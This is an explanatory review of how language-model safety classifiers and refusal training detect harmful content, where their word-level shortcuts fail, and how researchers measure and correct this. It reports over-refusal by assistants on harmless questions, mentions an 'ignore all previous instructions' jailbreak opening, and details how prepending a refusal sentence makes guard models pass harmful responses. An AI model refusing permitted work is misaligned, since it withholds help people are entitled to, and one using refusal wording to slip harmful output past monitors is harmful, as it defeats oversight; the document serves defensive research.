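# How Language Model Safety Classifiers Detect Harmful Content: The Cues They Use, Where Those Cues Fail, and How Detection Is Made More Robust

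## Safety classifiers, refusal training and the cues they use

A safety classifier is a program that labels text as safe or unsafe. Large language models are the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Companies that run these assistants use classifiers to catch requests for help with weapons, fraud, self-harm or cyberattacks, and to catch harmful answers before a user sees them. They also train the assistants to decline harmful requests. Neither safeguard has access to the person typing or to what that person does next, so both have to infer harm only from a message's wording and meaning.

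A network learns these inferences from examples that people or other models have labelled. Developers train it until its output matches the labels, so it can pick up any property that separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones, including properties that have little to do with harm. A *safety cue* is any property of a text that moves a detector's output towards safe or unsafe, and many failures of safety classifiers result from the cues they use. Developers rely on three kinds of detector: guard models, activation probes, and the assistant's own trained tendency to refuse.

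### Guard models

A guard model is a separate classifier, usually a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow task. An early example is Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a fine-tuned version of the smallest Llama 2 model. The researchers labelled about 14,000 prompts and responses and held back a quarter of them for evaluation. The model's input has four parts: a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction that names whose messages to judge, the conversation itself, and the required output format. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and if the content is unsafe, it lists the codes of the violated categories on the next line.

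A classifier's verdict depends on the list of harm categories it is given. In some training examples, Inan and colleagues removed the category that the text violated from the list and changed the label to safe, so that the model would learn to apply only the listed categories. "Unsafe" in this literature always means unsafe under a particular policy, and policies differ.

Beneath the verdict there is a number. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, define the *logit margin* of a guard model at the position where it computes its verdict:

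margin = ℓ(unsafe) − ℓ(safe)

Here ℓ(unsafe) is the logit of the token for an unsafe verdict and ℓ(safe) is the logit of the token for a safe one. If several tokens can express the same verdict, Chen and colleagues use the highest of their logits. A positive margin gives an unsafe verdict. If the model chooses only between the two verdicts, a margin m corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−m)) for "unsafe", so a margin of 0 means 50% and a margin of 2 means about 88%. The margin also shows how close a text is to the threshold. Texts with margins of −0.2 and −7 both pass as safe, but the first is much closer to being classified as unsafe.

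Guard models do both *prompt moderation*, which classifies the user's request, and *response moderation*, which classifies the assistant's answer with the request supplied as context. Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that recommends stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe but the answer falls under criminal planning, and a single label for the whole exchange would not show that difference.

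### Activation probes

While a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input instead of the text. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives a plain version of the recipe. He runs a prompt through the model, picks one layer, and averages that layer's activations over the last eight tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, the result is a vector x of 4,096 numbers. After rescaling each number so that none dominates merely by being large, the probe computes

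score = w · x + b

where w is a list of 4,096 weights and b is an offset, both fitted to labelled prompts. The score measures how far the prompt lies to one side of a flat boundary between the safe and the unsafe examples. Any change in the activations that runs parallel to that boundary leaves the score untouched.

As a control, Tsatsos also trains a classifier of the same form on word counts, with one weight per vocabulary word. If a probe sorts prompts no better than this classifier, the probe's success is not evidence that it detects anything beyond vocabulary.

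Probes are appealing mainly because they cost little to run. Checking every conversation with a second language model can double the running cost, whereas a probe reuses activations that the assistant computes anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), studied how to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as Gemini models prompted to act as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A function converts the probe's score to a number between 0 and 1, and the system can intervene if that number exceeds a threshold. Google has put such probes into Gemini. Kramár and colleagues got a still lower error by sending the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain to a full language model, though the error bars on that comparison are wide.

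Probes can cover answers as well as requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes probes that score an assistant's output token by token while the assistant is still writing. Those scores need smoothing over neighbouring tokens, since a single high value could otherwise flag a whole harmless answer. Probes can only be used with access to the internals of the model they monitor, whereas a guard model needs only the text.

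### The assistant's own refusals

An assistant also sorts requests when it declines some and answers others. *Refusal training* is fine-tuning that teaches it to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The model takes in the conversation and any standing instructions from the operator (the system prompt), then generates ordinary prose one token at a time. Because it produces no verdict token, someone has to read the reply and judge whether it amounts to a refusal.

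*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures *over-refusal*, which is when an assistant declines a harmless request. It contains 250 harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" (a programmer's phrase for stopping a running program), and 200 harmful questions in similar wording. Röttger and colleagues sorted the replies by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, where the assistant both declines and answers. Meta's Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partially refused another 21.6%. Without its system prompt, it fully refused 14%. The drop shows that a few lines of instructions can greatly change an assistant's threshold for refusing, even when its training stays the same.

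*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared safety training with an outside filter on 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, all in the roundabout phrasing of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past an assistant's safeguards). An assistant without the extra safety training complied with 79.8% of the harmful prompts. Safety training reduced that to 2.3%, and filtering the untrained assistant with the paper's guard model, also called WildGuard, reduced it to 2.4%. The safety-trained assistant refused three of the harmless prompts (1.2%), and the filtered assistant refused one (0.4%). The two approaches appear to perform about equally well, but the test favoured both, because their training data came from the same method of generating jailbreaks as the test prompts. Kramár and colleagues add a monitor because they think current training methods do not make refusal robust enough against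 determined misuse.

### Three labels that are easy to confuse

Prompt harm, response harm and refusal are separate properties. If a user asks for something dangerous and the assistant politely declines, the prompt is harmful but the response is a harmless refusal. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, the response is harmless whether the assistant explains the command or lectures the user about violence, so a label for response harm does not distinguish a good answer from an over-refusal. Rao and colleagues use this example to argue for a separate refusal label.

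They also tested Llama Guard 2, a successor to Inan and colleagues' model. It has no refusal output, so they counted its "safe" verdicts as refusals and its "unsafe" verdicts as compliance. They measured how well it spotted refusals using F1 (defined below), which combines missed cases and false alarms. On responses to XSTest questions, Llama Guard 2 scored 64.1 out of 100, compared with 92.8 for WildGuard, which they trained on all three labels.

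The confusion can enter through the training data too. Much of the research on guard models draws on two public collections:

- *WildGuardMix*, which Rao and colleagues assembled, holds about 92,000 examples with labels for prompt harm, response harm and refusal. It mixes direct requests, jailbreaks and real user messages.
- *Aegis 2.0*, which Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis2.0*, built at the chip maker NVIDIA, holds 34,248 examples, with 12 main risk categories and 9 finer ones.

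The annotators of Aegis 2.0 labelled whole conversations. If a conversation is safe, the response must be safe too, but an unsafe conversation may consist of a harmful request and a proper refusal. Ghosh and colleagues therefore had three language models vote on whether each response in an unsafe conversation was harmful. Guard models trained with these separate response labels did substantially better at response moderation than models trained with the conversation label. Ghosh and colleagues also found that the model that wrote most of their responses rarely refused, so they added 5,200 synthetic refusals. A response that contains a refusal phrase can still be harmful, because harmful content can follow the phrase. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found no such case among the responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix.

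Human labels are noisy. Three annotators independently judged each item in the WildGuardMix test set, and Rao and colleagues measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.72 for refusal, 0.55 for prompt harm and 0.50 for response harm. People agree more readily on whether an assistant refused than on whether a text is harmful, and their disagreement about harm limits how reliably a detector trained on such labels can identify it.

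### Surface cues, semantic cues and shortcuts

A *surface cue* is a safety cue in the wording or form of a text, such as an alarming verb, a stock phrase or a sentence pattern. The questions "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a person?" share a sentence pattern and an alarming verb, but one asker wants to stop a program and the other wants to cause a death. What the asker wants to bring about is a *semantic cue*, which stays the same when the wording changes. For example, someone who asks how to end a frozen program is still asking something harmless, but without the alarming verb.

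A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine whether a text is harmful. The word "kill" is a shortcut if most training prompts that contain it are harmful. The most obvious shortcuts are surface cues, but a topic can be one too. A question about the history of dynamite is harmless, but it is about explosives however it is worded.

A network can learn to detect a verb instead of a prompt's meaning if both predict the training labels equally well. Imagine 10,000 training prompts, of which 100 contain "kill", all of them harmful. One possible detector flags those prompts because of the verb, and another flags them because they ask for help with violence. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, averaged over the examples. If the two detectors give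 the same probabilities on all 10,000 prompts, they have the same loss, so the training signal does not favour the one that uses meaning. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) argues that guard models trained to predict a verdict token can learn any function that separates the classes on the training data, and that the loss never requires them to account for the rest of the text.

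If two of the 100 prompts are about software, the verb-based detector gets them wrong, but two errors in 10,000 examples add little to the average loss, and a large network may memorise them. Training therefore pushes the model only weakly towards using meaning. A given guard model may still not rely on the verb, because a language model has learned a great deal about what sentences mean before fine-tuning and may use that knowledge. A good score on examples like the training data can't show whether it relies on the verb or the meaning.

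The obvious remedy is to train on more counterexamples. For WildGuardMix, Rao and colleagues wrote harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, following XSTest's categories, and others on sensitive but safe topics. The training set has about 6,000 of these in direct form, compared with about 16,500 direct harmful requests. Another approach is to use word statistics while trying to limit their influence. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) count how often each word occurs in safe and unsafe contexts, and penalise some training errors more heavily when the word usually occurs in contexts that match the correct label. The extra penalty applies to "kill" in a question about killing someone, but drops to zero in a question about killing a computer process, where the model has to learn from the context alone. Their method treats a word as evidence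 that context can override, which seems right.

### Measuring a detector

*Unsafe recall* is the share of unsafe texts that a detector flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of safe texts that it flags. The table gives invented counts for one detector on two test sets.

| Test set | Unsafe texts flagged | Safe texts flagged | Unsafe recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
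| Same source as the training data | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 80% | 5% | 0.71 |
| New source | 55 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 55% | 10% | 0.45 |

F1 combines unsafe recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are unsafe. It equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of unsafe texts flagged, FP the number of safe texts flagged, and FN the number of unsafe texts missed. For the upper row, that is 160/(160 + 45 + 20), or 0.71. F1 also depends on the proportion of unsafe texts in the test set. On a set of 500 unsafe and 500 safe texts, the same detector, still flagging 80% of unsafe texts and 5% of safe ones, would have an F1 of 0.86.

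When a detector has an adjustable threshold, setting it to catch more unsafe texts also means wrongly flagging more safe ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a middle category for controversial texts, which an operator can treat strictly or loosely. Chen and colleagues' figures for texts of about 250 words imply that one version catches 87.9% of unsafe texts and wrongly flags 15.3% of safe ones in the strict setting, compared with 56.5% and 3.6% in the loose one. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe text gets a higher score than a random safe one. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most harmful texts at the low false positive rate that an operator with millions of harmless users needs. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports a deployed classifier with an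 AUROC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful cases when its false positive rate was held to 1%.

The lower row of the table reports an *out-of-distribution test*, which uses data from a source the detector was not trained on. It is the easiest check for shortcuts, because a phrase that marks harmful prompts in one collection may not mark them in another. Islam and Surdeanu's largest model, trained on Aegis 2.0, reached an F1 of 87.5 out of 100 on Aegis 2.0's own test prompts, 79.0 on WildGuardMix and 70.0 on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages. The three collections define unsafe text differently, and F1 changes with the share of unsafe texts, so even a detector that ignored shortcuts and judged only meaning would probably lose some of those points.

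## Words and phrases that make a prompt look harmful

When a detector does worse on a new source, it may be relying on a shortcut, but the lower score does not show which one. To test whether a particular word is responsible, researchers change that word and check whether the verdict changes.

### Measuring reliance on a word

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which gives every word a fixed weight and adds the weights up. Suppose one has a bias (a starting score) of −1.5, a weight of +2.5 for "kill" and −0.4 for "process", and a weight of zero for every other word. Its score for "How do I kill a Python process?" is

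−1.5 + 2.5 − 0.4 = 0.6

which corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.6)), or about 0.65, that the prompt is unsafe. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags a harmless question. The word "process" is slightly reassuring, but not enough to offset "kill". If the user writes "stop" instead, the score falls to −1.9 and the probability to 0.13. The user wants the same thing in both versions, so only the wording can explain the change of verdict.

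In this classifier, "kill" adds 2.5 to the score of any sentence that contains it. In a neural network, a word's contribution depends on the words around it, so researchers have to measure it in real sentences. They replace one word in many prompts, keep the rest of each prompt the same, and count the verdicts that change. They need to count changes from safe to unsafe separately from changes from unsafe to safe, because 20 of each would leave the overall rate of unsafe verdicts unchanged.

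The exchange also must not change the correct label, but deleting a word often does. LEG, Islam and Surdeanu's guardrail, classifies a prompt and marks the words that make it unsafe. To check that its verdicts depend on those words, they masked the ones it had marked most confidently and ran the classifier again. When the largest version was trained and tested on Aegis 2.0, its F1 fell from 87.8 to 66.1 with one word masked and to 37.8 with three. When it was trained and tested on WildGuardMix, its F1 fell from 88.0 to 77.7 with three words masked. So the marked words affect the verdict. But masking "bomb" in a request for bomb-making instructions removes most of what makes the request harmful, so a detector that judged only meaning would change its verdict too.

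Attribution methods divide a classifier's score among all the words of a prompt. One of them, LIME, makes many copies of the prompt with random words removed (Islam and Surdeanu used 1,500 per prompt), records the classifier's probability for each copy, and fits a linear model to the results. The fit gives more weight to copies closer to the original, so the model's coefficients describe how the classifier behaves on similar versions of that one prompt.

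Another method, SHAP, masks words in different combinations and averages each word's effect. Suppose a classifier's probability for "unsafe" is 0.1 when "kill" and "person" are both masked, 0.5 when only "kill" is visible, 0.2 when only "person" is visible, and 0.9 when both are visible. Revealing "kill" adds 0.4 if "person" is masked and 0.7 if "person" is visible, so "kill" gets the average, 0.55. The same calculation gives "person" 0.25, and the two values add up to the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

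Islam and Surdeanu asked GPT-4o-mini to list the words that make each prompt unsafe, then compared its lists with the words that LIME, SHAP and LEG picked out. On WildGuardMix, LIME reached an F1 of 33.4, SHAP 39.9, and LEG's own word labels 75.8. They conclude that explanations added after training are less reliable. They may be right, but a classifier that relied on shortcuts would base its decisions on words that GPT-4o-mini did not list, so a correct explanation of that classifier would get a low score.

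### Questions and commands

The words that best predict a label in the training data need not be alarming at all. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, ranked the words in the training data of two guard models by a measure called local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Here p(w, y) is the share of all prompts that contain the word w and have the label y, p(y | w) is the share of prompts containing w that have the label y, and p(y) is the share of all prompts with that label. In an invented set of 10,000 prompts, half of them harmful, "write" appears in 2,000 prompts, of which 1,600 are harmful. Its LMI with the harmful label is 0.16 × ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.075. A word that appears in only 20 prompts, all of them harmful, has an LMI of 0.002 × ln(1/0.5), or about 0.0014. LMI therefore tends to be higher for common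 words that are moderately associated with a label than for rare words that predict it perfectly.

In WildGuardMix, the five tokens most strongly associated with the safe label are the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". The words associated with harm include "Write", "Generate" and "Create". Much of the dataset is synthetic, and its safe prompts are typically questions while its harmful prompts are typically commands. A detector could therefore classify many training examples correctly from sentence form alone.

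To test whether guard models had learned this association, Tasawong and colleagues took the 100 words most associated with harm and strung together between 1 and 100 of them in no particular order. The strings have no meaning, so the researchers counted "safe" as the correct verdict. WildGuard and NemoGuard, a guard model that NVIDIA trained on Aegis 2.0, generally flagged more strings as the number of harm-associated words grew, which did not happen with random words. Safe-associated words had the opposite effect on both models, and the effect was larger on NemoGuard than on WildGuard. The experiment shows that the models learned the association, but because users don't write prompts like these, it doesn't show how often the association determines the verdict on a real prompt.

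The researchers then ran six guard models on real cases from six test sets. The table gives their figures for WildGuard. The middle columns show the percentage of words in each set's harmless prompts that come from the two lists. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

| Data | Safe-associated words | Harm-associated words | WildGuard's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, training | 33.0 | 16.5 | – |
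| WildGuardMix, test | 17.5 | 27.6 | 92.6 |
| XSTest | 29.4 | 13.2 | 98.4 |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7 | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3 | 26.3 | 58.2 |
| ToxicChat | 10.7 | 23.8 | 57.4 |
| OR-Bench | 14.6 | 29.8 | 39.9 |

Tasawong and colleagues argue that WildGuard wrongly flags harmless prompts when their vocabulary differs from that of its training data. XSTest fits this explanation well, since its harmless prompts resemble the training data most and WildGuard's precision is highest there. The other results in the table fit less well. The harmless prompts in WildGuardMix's test set and in OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, contain nearly the same shares of both kinds of word, but WildGuard's precision is 92.6% on WildGuardMix and 39.9% on OR-Bench. Precision also depends on how many harmful prompts a test set contains and on what its makers count as harmful, so the word shares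 can't explain the differences by themselves.

WildGuard's results on XSTest's harmful prompts suggest that guard models do more than detect keywords. Safe-associated words make up 36.2% of the prompts' text and harm-associated words 13.5%, close to the proportions in a safe training prompt. A detector that only counted words from the two lists would have missed most of these prompts, but WildGuard flagged 91.5% of them.

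In the last experiment, the researchers tried to remove the effect of the words themselves. They shuffled each prompt's words to destroy its meaning, ran WildGuard on the shuffled version, and subtracted part of that score from the original one. When they corrected for harm-associated words, average precision rose from 69.2% to as much as 75.0%, but recall fell from 93.6% to 86.3%. F1 rose from 79.6 to 80.8 at best. When they corrected for safe-associated words, recall rose slightly, precision fell, and F1 only got worse.

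So the words are often useful evidence, and discounting them everywhere removes correct verdicts as well as wrong ones. Shuffling also leaves some of the meaning intact, because a jumbled request for a bomb is still recognisable as one. Tasawong and colleagues recommend addressing shortcuts during training instead. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) does this by pairing harmful examples with harmless counterparts on the same topic.

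### False alarms on harmless prompts

Meaningful, harmless prompts that contain suspicious words are a more natural test than strings of disconnected words. Lek and colleagues used NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts with one, two or three words typical of prompt injection (text meant to slip new instructions to an assistant). Granite, IBM's guard model, flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard went from none to 3.5%, and Llama Guard 4 from none to 2.7%. All three rates rose with the number of suspicious words, though the counts are small (Qwen3Guard's 3.5% is four prompts).

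ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, flagged none of the prompts, perhaps only because it seldom flags anything. The version Tasawong and colleagues tested caught just 42.2% of the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix's test set.

Training against prompt injection can also make assistants refuse harmless text. Li and Zhao (2026) report in *The Autonomy Tax* that four models trained this way refused between 25% and 71% of 61 harmless technical texts containing security terms.

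Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, read through a sample of their own guard model's errors. GLiGuard is a small model trained on WildGuardMix that also names a category of harm. Its false alarms included:

- *Figurative or innocent uses of a harsh word.* A question about whether one can "charge people for a newsletter" came out as non-violent crime.
- *Sensitive topics that a prompt merely mentions.* GLiGuard classified a question about asking someone out on a date as sexual content, and one about the worst part of family gatherings as hate and discrimination.
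- *Suspicious openings.* One prompt began by telling the assistant to ignore all previous instructions, which is common in jailbreaks, and then asked it to act as an experienced marketer. GLiGuard flagged it as unethical conduct.

Zaratiana and colleagues attribute these errors to the model relying on surface cues and giving too little weight to context. This is plausible for "charge", but they didn't test it by replacing any words. They also give no counts, so it is unclear how common each kind of error is. The question about family gatherings contains no obviously alarming word. Some of the short prompts, such as "Her email inbox.", provide so little context that the model could reach a cautious verdict without relying on such cues.

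The GLiGuard paper disputes many benchmark labels. One test set labels "How much is a fatal dose?" as safe, but GLiGuard flagged it. Another labels a question about how to "wipe out the competition" as unsafe, but GLiGuard classified it as safe. GLiGuard's developers were grading their own model and had some reason to side with it, but both classifications seem defensible. If annotators label a prompt unsafe because of a violent figure of speech, a detector trained on their labels will learn to do the same.

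*Paved with True Intents* (2026) found a similar pattern in a classifier fine-tuned to describe the user's intent along with its verdict. The classifier described the intent of some harmless prompts correctly but still labelled them harmful, apparently because of the alarming words in its own description. All four models in that analysis flagged a request for "hot truth or dare tasks" for a party. On ToxicChat's real user messages, 52% of the classifier's errors were false alarms, but on WildGuardMix's test set, which contains many jailbreaks, 69% were harmful prompts it had missed. *The Illusion of Intent* found that activation probes can also depend on vocabulary.

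### Changing one phrase in a request to an assistant

An assistant's answers can depend on single words too. In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026) tested six assistants, but no guard models, on 75 ordinary requests for film and television recommendations, each with a note that the user was a teenager. The researchers then replaced one phrase in each request with "explicit", "naughty" or "vulgar", so that a request for "engaging" series became one for "explicit" series. A language model judged whether each answer was suitable for a teenager, counting refusals as suitable.

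Without the alarming word, the assistants often ignored the user's age. Qwen3.5-27B recommended something unsuitable in 80.0% of its answers to the ordinary requests. When the request contained "naughty", that fell to 22.7%. Here are the results for that word in four of the assistants:

| Assistant | Unsuitable, original | Unsuitable, "naughty" | Became suitable | Became unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
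| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.0% | 22.7% | 46 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 58.7% | 20.0% | 33 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.0% | 24 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.3% | 93.3% | 0 | 45 |

The last two columns count the requests whose verdict changed. Misra and colleagues tested significance with McNemar's test, which uses only these changed pairs to check whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would produce. The difference was not significant for Claude Haiku 4.5. Its overall rate moved by less than three points with "vulgar", although 34 of its 75 verdicts changed, 16 in one direction and 18 in the other. Some of these changes may be due to instability rather than the word itself, since Röttger and colleagues found that minimal changes to a prompt can turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse. Swapping one harmless adjective for another would show how many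 verdicts change anyway.

Gemini 3 Flash took the user's age into account less often with all three words, presumably because it supplied the kind of film the user had asked for. The experiment's main weakness is that asking for an explicit film is different from asking for an engaging one, and Misra and colleagues concede that the assistants may be responding partly to that difference. The word is a semantic cue as well as a surface cue, unlike "kill" in a question about software. Still, the recommendations should suit the user's age in both cases, and most of these assistants took age into account much more often when the request sounded improper.

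The researchers used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, to find where in the network the word has its effect. They ran a model on the original request and stored one layer's activations at the position of the word, such as "engaging". They then ran it on the version with "explicit", replaced the activations at the same position and layer with the stored ones, and let the model finish its answer. If the answer changed, that position in that layer still held information that affected it. They did this layer by layer and in both directions, for 51 pairs in which the two words take up the same number of tokens.

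Patching the early layers of Gemma-12B and Qwen3.5-4B changed how often their answers were unsuitable, but the effect disappeared before the middle layers. Early layers mostly process individual words and their immediate surroundings, so Misra and colleagues suggest that the word may trigger the safety behaviour regardless of the broader context.

The experiment doesn't establish that. Attention copies information between positions, so after a few layers other positions may already hold the information about the word that later layers use, and overwriting the original position then has no effect. The result would be the same if later layers combined the word with the rest of the request and used the meaning of the whole.

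*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports this kind of late processing in the same model, Qwen3.5-4B. Early layers detect a harmful word, but late layers add its effect on refusal. The two findings are compatible because Misra and colleagues patched the word's own position, whereas *Which Words a Model Fears* measured refusal where the answer begins.

In one study, researchers scored every word in eight assistants' vocabularies by how strongly it pushes them towards refusing, and the scores predicted the effect of inserting or replacing words in new prompts. The rankings were only moderately similar between assistants, though 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight. Words that the researchers had expected to make refusal less likely, such as "educational" and "professional", did not, which is a good reason to measure the effect of words instead of guessing it. Refusal training can also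 link refusal to harmless phrases.

The evidence for a shortcut is clearer when the word is irrelevant to the correct label. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) tested film reviews containing actors' names, which don't determine whether a review is favourable. It traced the names' effect to particular attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. These heads pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review, and selectively switching them off can reduce the effect.

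### What a high XSTest score shows

Islam and Surdeanu also tested LEG on XSTest, whose harmless questions contain alarming words. The largest version, trained on WildGuardMix, had an F1 of 92.9, the highest of the guard models they compared, and a false positive rate of 1.6%. These figures correspond to 4 of the 250 harmless questions wrongly flagged and 23 of the 200 harmful ones missed. Islam and Surdeanu infer that LEG has learned to judge words in context rather than rely on superficial lexical cues.

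The same model trained on Aegis 2.0 had an F1 of 78.0 and wrongly flagged 22.0% of the harmless questions. The architecture and training method were the same, so the difference comes from the data. WildGuardMix contains harmless prompts modelled on XSTest's categories, so a model trained on it was trained on examples very similar to the test questions. Teaching the model to mark unsafe words made less difference. Compared with an otherwise similar classifier, it lowered the false positive rate in four of six comparisons, left it unchanged in one and raised it slightly in another.

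A high score on XSTest does not guarantee that a classifier will avoid flagging harmless prompts on other benchmarks. WildGuard's F1 on XSTest is 94.8, higher than LEG's, yet three in five of the prompts it flagged on OR-Bench were harmless. Röttger and colleagues, who created XSTest, warn that it has only "negative predictive power", meaning that a bad result reveals a specific weakness but a good one does not necessarily show a general strength. XSTest's prompts are short, simple questions in English.

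In WildGuardMix, question words and question marks predict the safe label, so a detector trained on it could label "How do I kill a Python process?" as safe partly because it is a question. Question form can't fully explain LEG's score, because LEG also caught 177 of the harmful questions. The score does show that LEG resists XSTest's alarming words in the kind of sentence XSTest uses. To test for reliance on sentence form, researchers could rewrite the harmless questions as commands and count how many verdicts change.

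## How refusal wording and prompt content mislead response classifiers

In the training data for response classifiers, refusals are almost always labeled "harmless". Feng and colleagues counted the labels on responses to harmful prompts in two datasets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced GR-Train, a set of about 127,000 examples with written reasoning steps, to train guard models that reason before they give a verdict.

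| Response to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

A classifier that labelled every refusal harmless and every other response harmful would correctly label 89% of these WildGuardMix responses and 93% of the GR-Train ones. Training therefore pushes a guard model strongly towards detecting refusals and much less towards examining what a response contains.

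Feng and colleagues trace the imbalance to how researchers collect responses. Safety-trained assistants usually decline harmful requests, so they are a convenient source of harmless responses, while models without that training supply the harmful ones. For WildGuardMix, Rao and colleagues sent each synthetic prompt to eight models, some of them uncensored, with an instruction either to refuse or to comply. They then used GPT-4's labels to sort out responses that didn't match the instruction. They also had GPT-4 write 1,167 compliant answers of kinds that an early classifier had got wrong, many with caveats or warnings. Most of those answer harmless prompts, so few of them combine cautious wording with harmful content.

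The zero in the table partly results from how Rao and colleagues define compliance. They count a response that refuses and then complies as compliance, so a harmful response of that kind belongs in the bottom row. The audit found no response in WildGuardMix labeled both harmful and a refusal, but harmful responses could still contain refusal phrases.

Harmful content can follow a refusal phrase, and the phrase doesn't reliably indicate a refusal. When Rao and colleagues used a keyword list to detect refusals in responses to XSTest questions, they got an F1 of 71.0, compared with 92.8 for WildGuard.

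### Measuring the refusal-cue shortcut

Feng and colleagues use the term *refusal-cue shortcut* for a guard model's tendency to pass a harmful response because it contains refusal wording. To measure it, they added one refusal sentence to each response whose correct label was "harmful", leaving the prompt and original text unchanged. The correct label stays the same because the harmful content is still there. This test is cleaner than masking words, which can remove the harm along with the cue.

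The *detection failure rate* (DFR) is the share of all truly harmful responses that a guard flags in their original form but passes as harmless after the addition of at least one of three refusal sentences:

DFR = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxₚ F(i, p)

Here N is the number of harmful responses. F(i, p) is 1 if the guard flags the original response i but passes it with sentence p added, and 0 otherwise. Taking the maximum over the three sentences counts each response at most once. As a control, the researchers repeated the test with three sentences that contain no refusal, one of them an unrelated fact.

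The tests covered nine guard models from six families. The table gives percentages for the 282 harmful responses in WildGuardMix's test set, with the sentence placed at the start of each one. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Guard model | Training data | Unsafe recall, original responses | DFR, refusal sentences | DFR, control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
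| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 67.38 | 37.72 | 0.71 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 74.11 | 21.71 | 4.98 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 75.53 | 15.96 | 5.67 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 64.18 | 18.09 | 4.61 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 62.41 | 6.38 | 4.26 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 76.60 | 8.87 | 4.96 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 81.21 | 6.03 | 3.90 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis 2.0 | 71.28 | 5.57 | 5.28 |
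| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis 2.0 | 64.89 | 4.93 | 3.55 |

WildGuard failed on more than half of the harmful responses it had initially caught. It caught 67.38% of all the harmful responses, and its failure rate of 37.72% is also a share of all of them, even though only responses it had caught can count as failures. The control sentences changed its verdict on only two responses.

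For other guards, much of the effect came from adding any sentence at all, as the control column shows. The two guards trained on Aegis 2.0 data failed only slightly more often with a refusal than with a control. The gap here was nearly as small for the larger versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, at about two percentage points, or six responses. Llama Guard 3 8B did worse on Aegis 2.0's own test set, where its failure rate was 12.18%.

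Smaller versions generally failed more often. Averaged over two test sets and three positions for the added sentence, the smaller version's failure rate was higher by 6.3 points for GuardReasoner, 7.5 for Llama Guard 3 and 7.0 for Qwen3Guard.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether particular words were responsible by giving WildGuard parts of a refusal sentence. A part that expressed no refusal changed none of its verdicts, an incomplete refusal changed 4.63%, and the complete sentence changed 21.35%. WildGuard therefore seems to respond to how fully a sentence expresses a refusal, so this shortcut depends at least partly on meaning. It is still a shortcut, because a response that contains a refusal can be harmful elsewhere.

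General-purpose language models have a similar weakness when researchers use them to grade safety. *Safer or Luckier? (2025)* tested whether apologies sway such graders, on the reasoning that assistants usually apologise when they refuse unsafe requests. It concludes that the graders are not robust to such artifacts.

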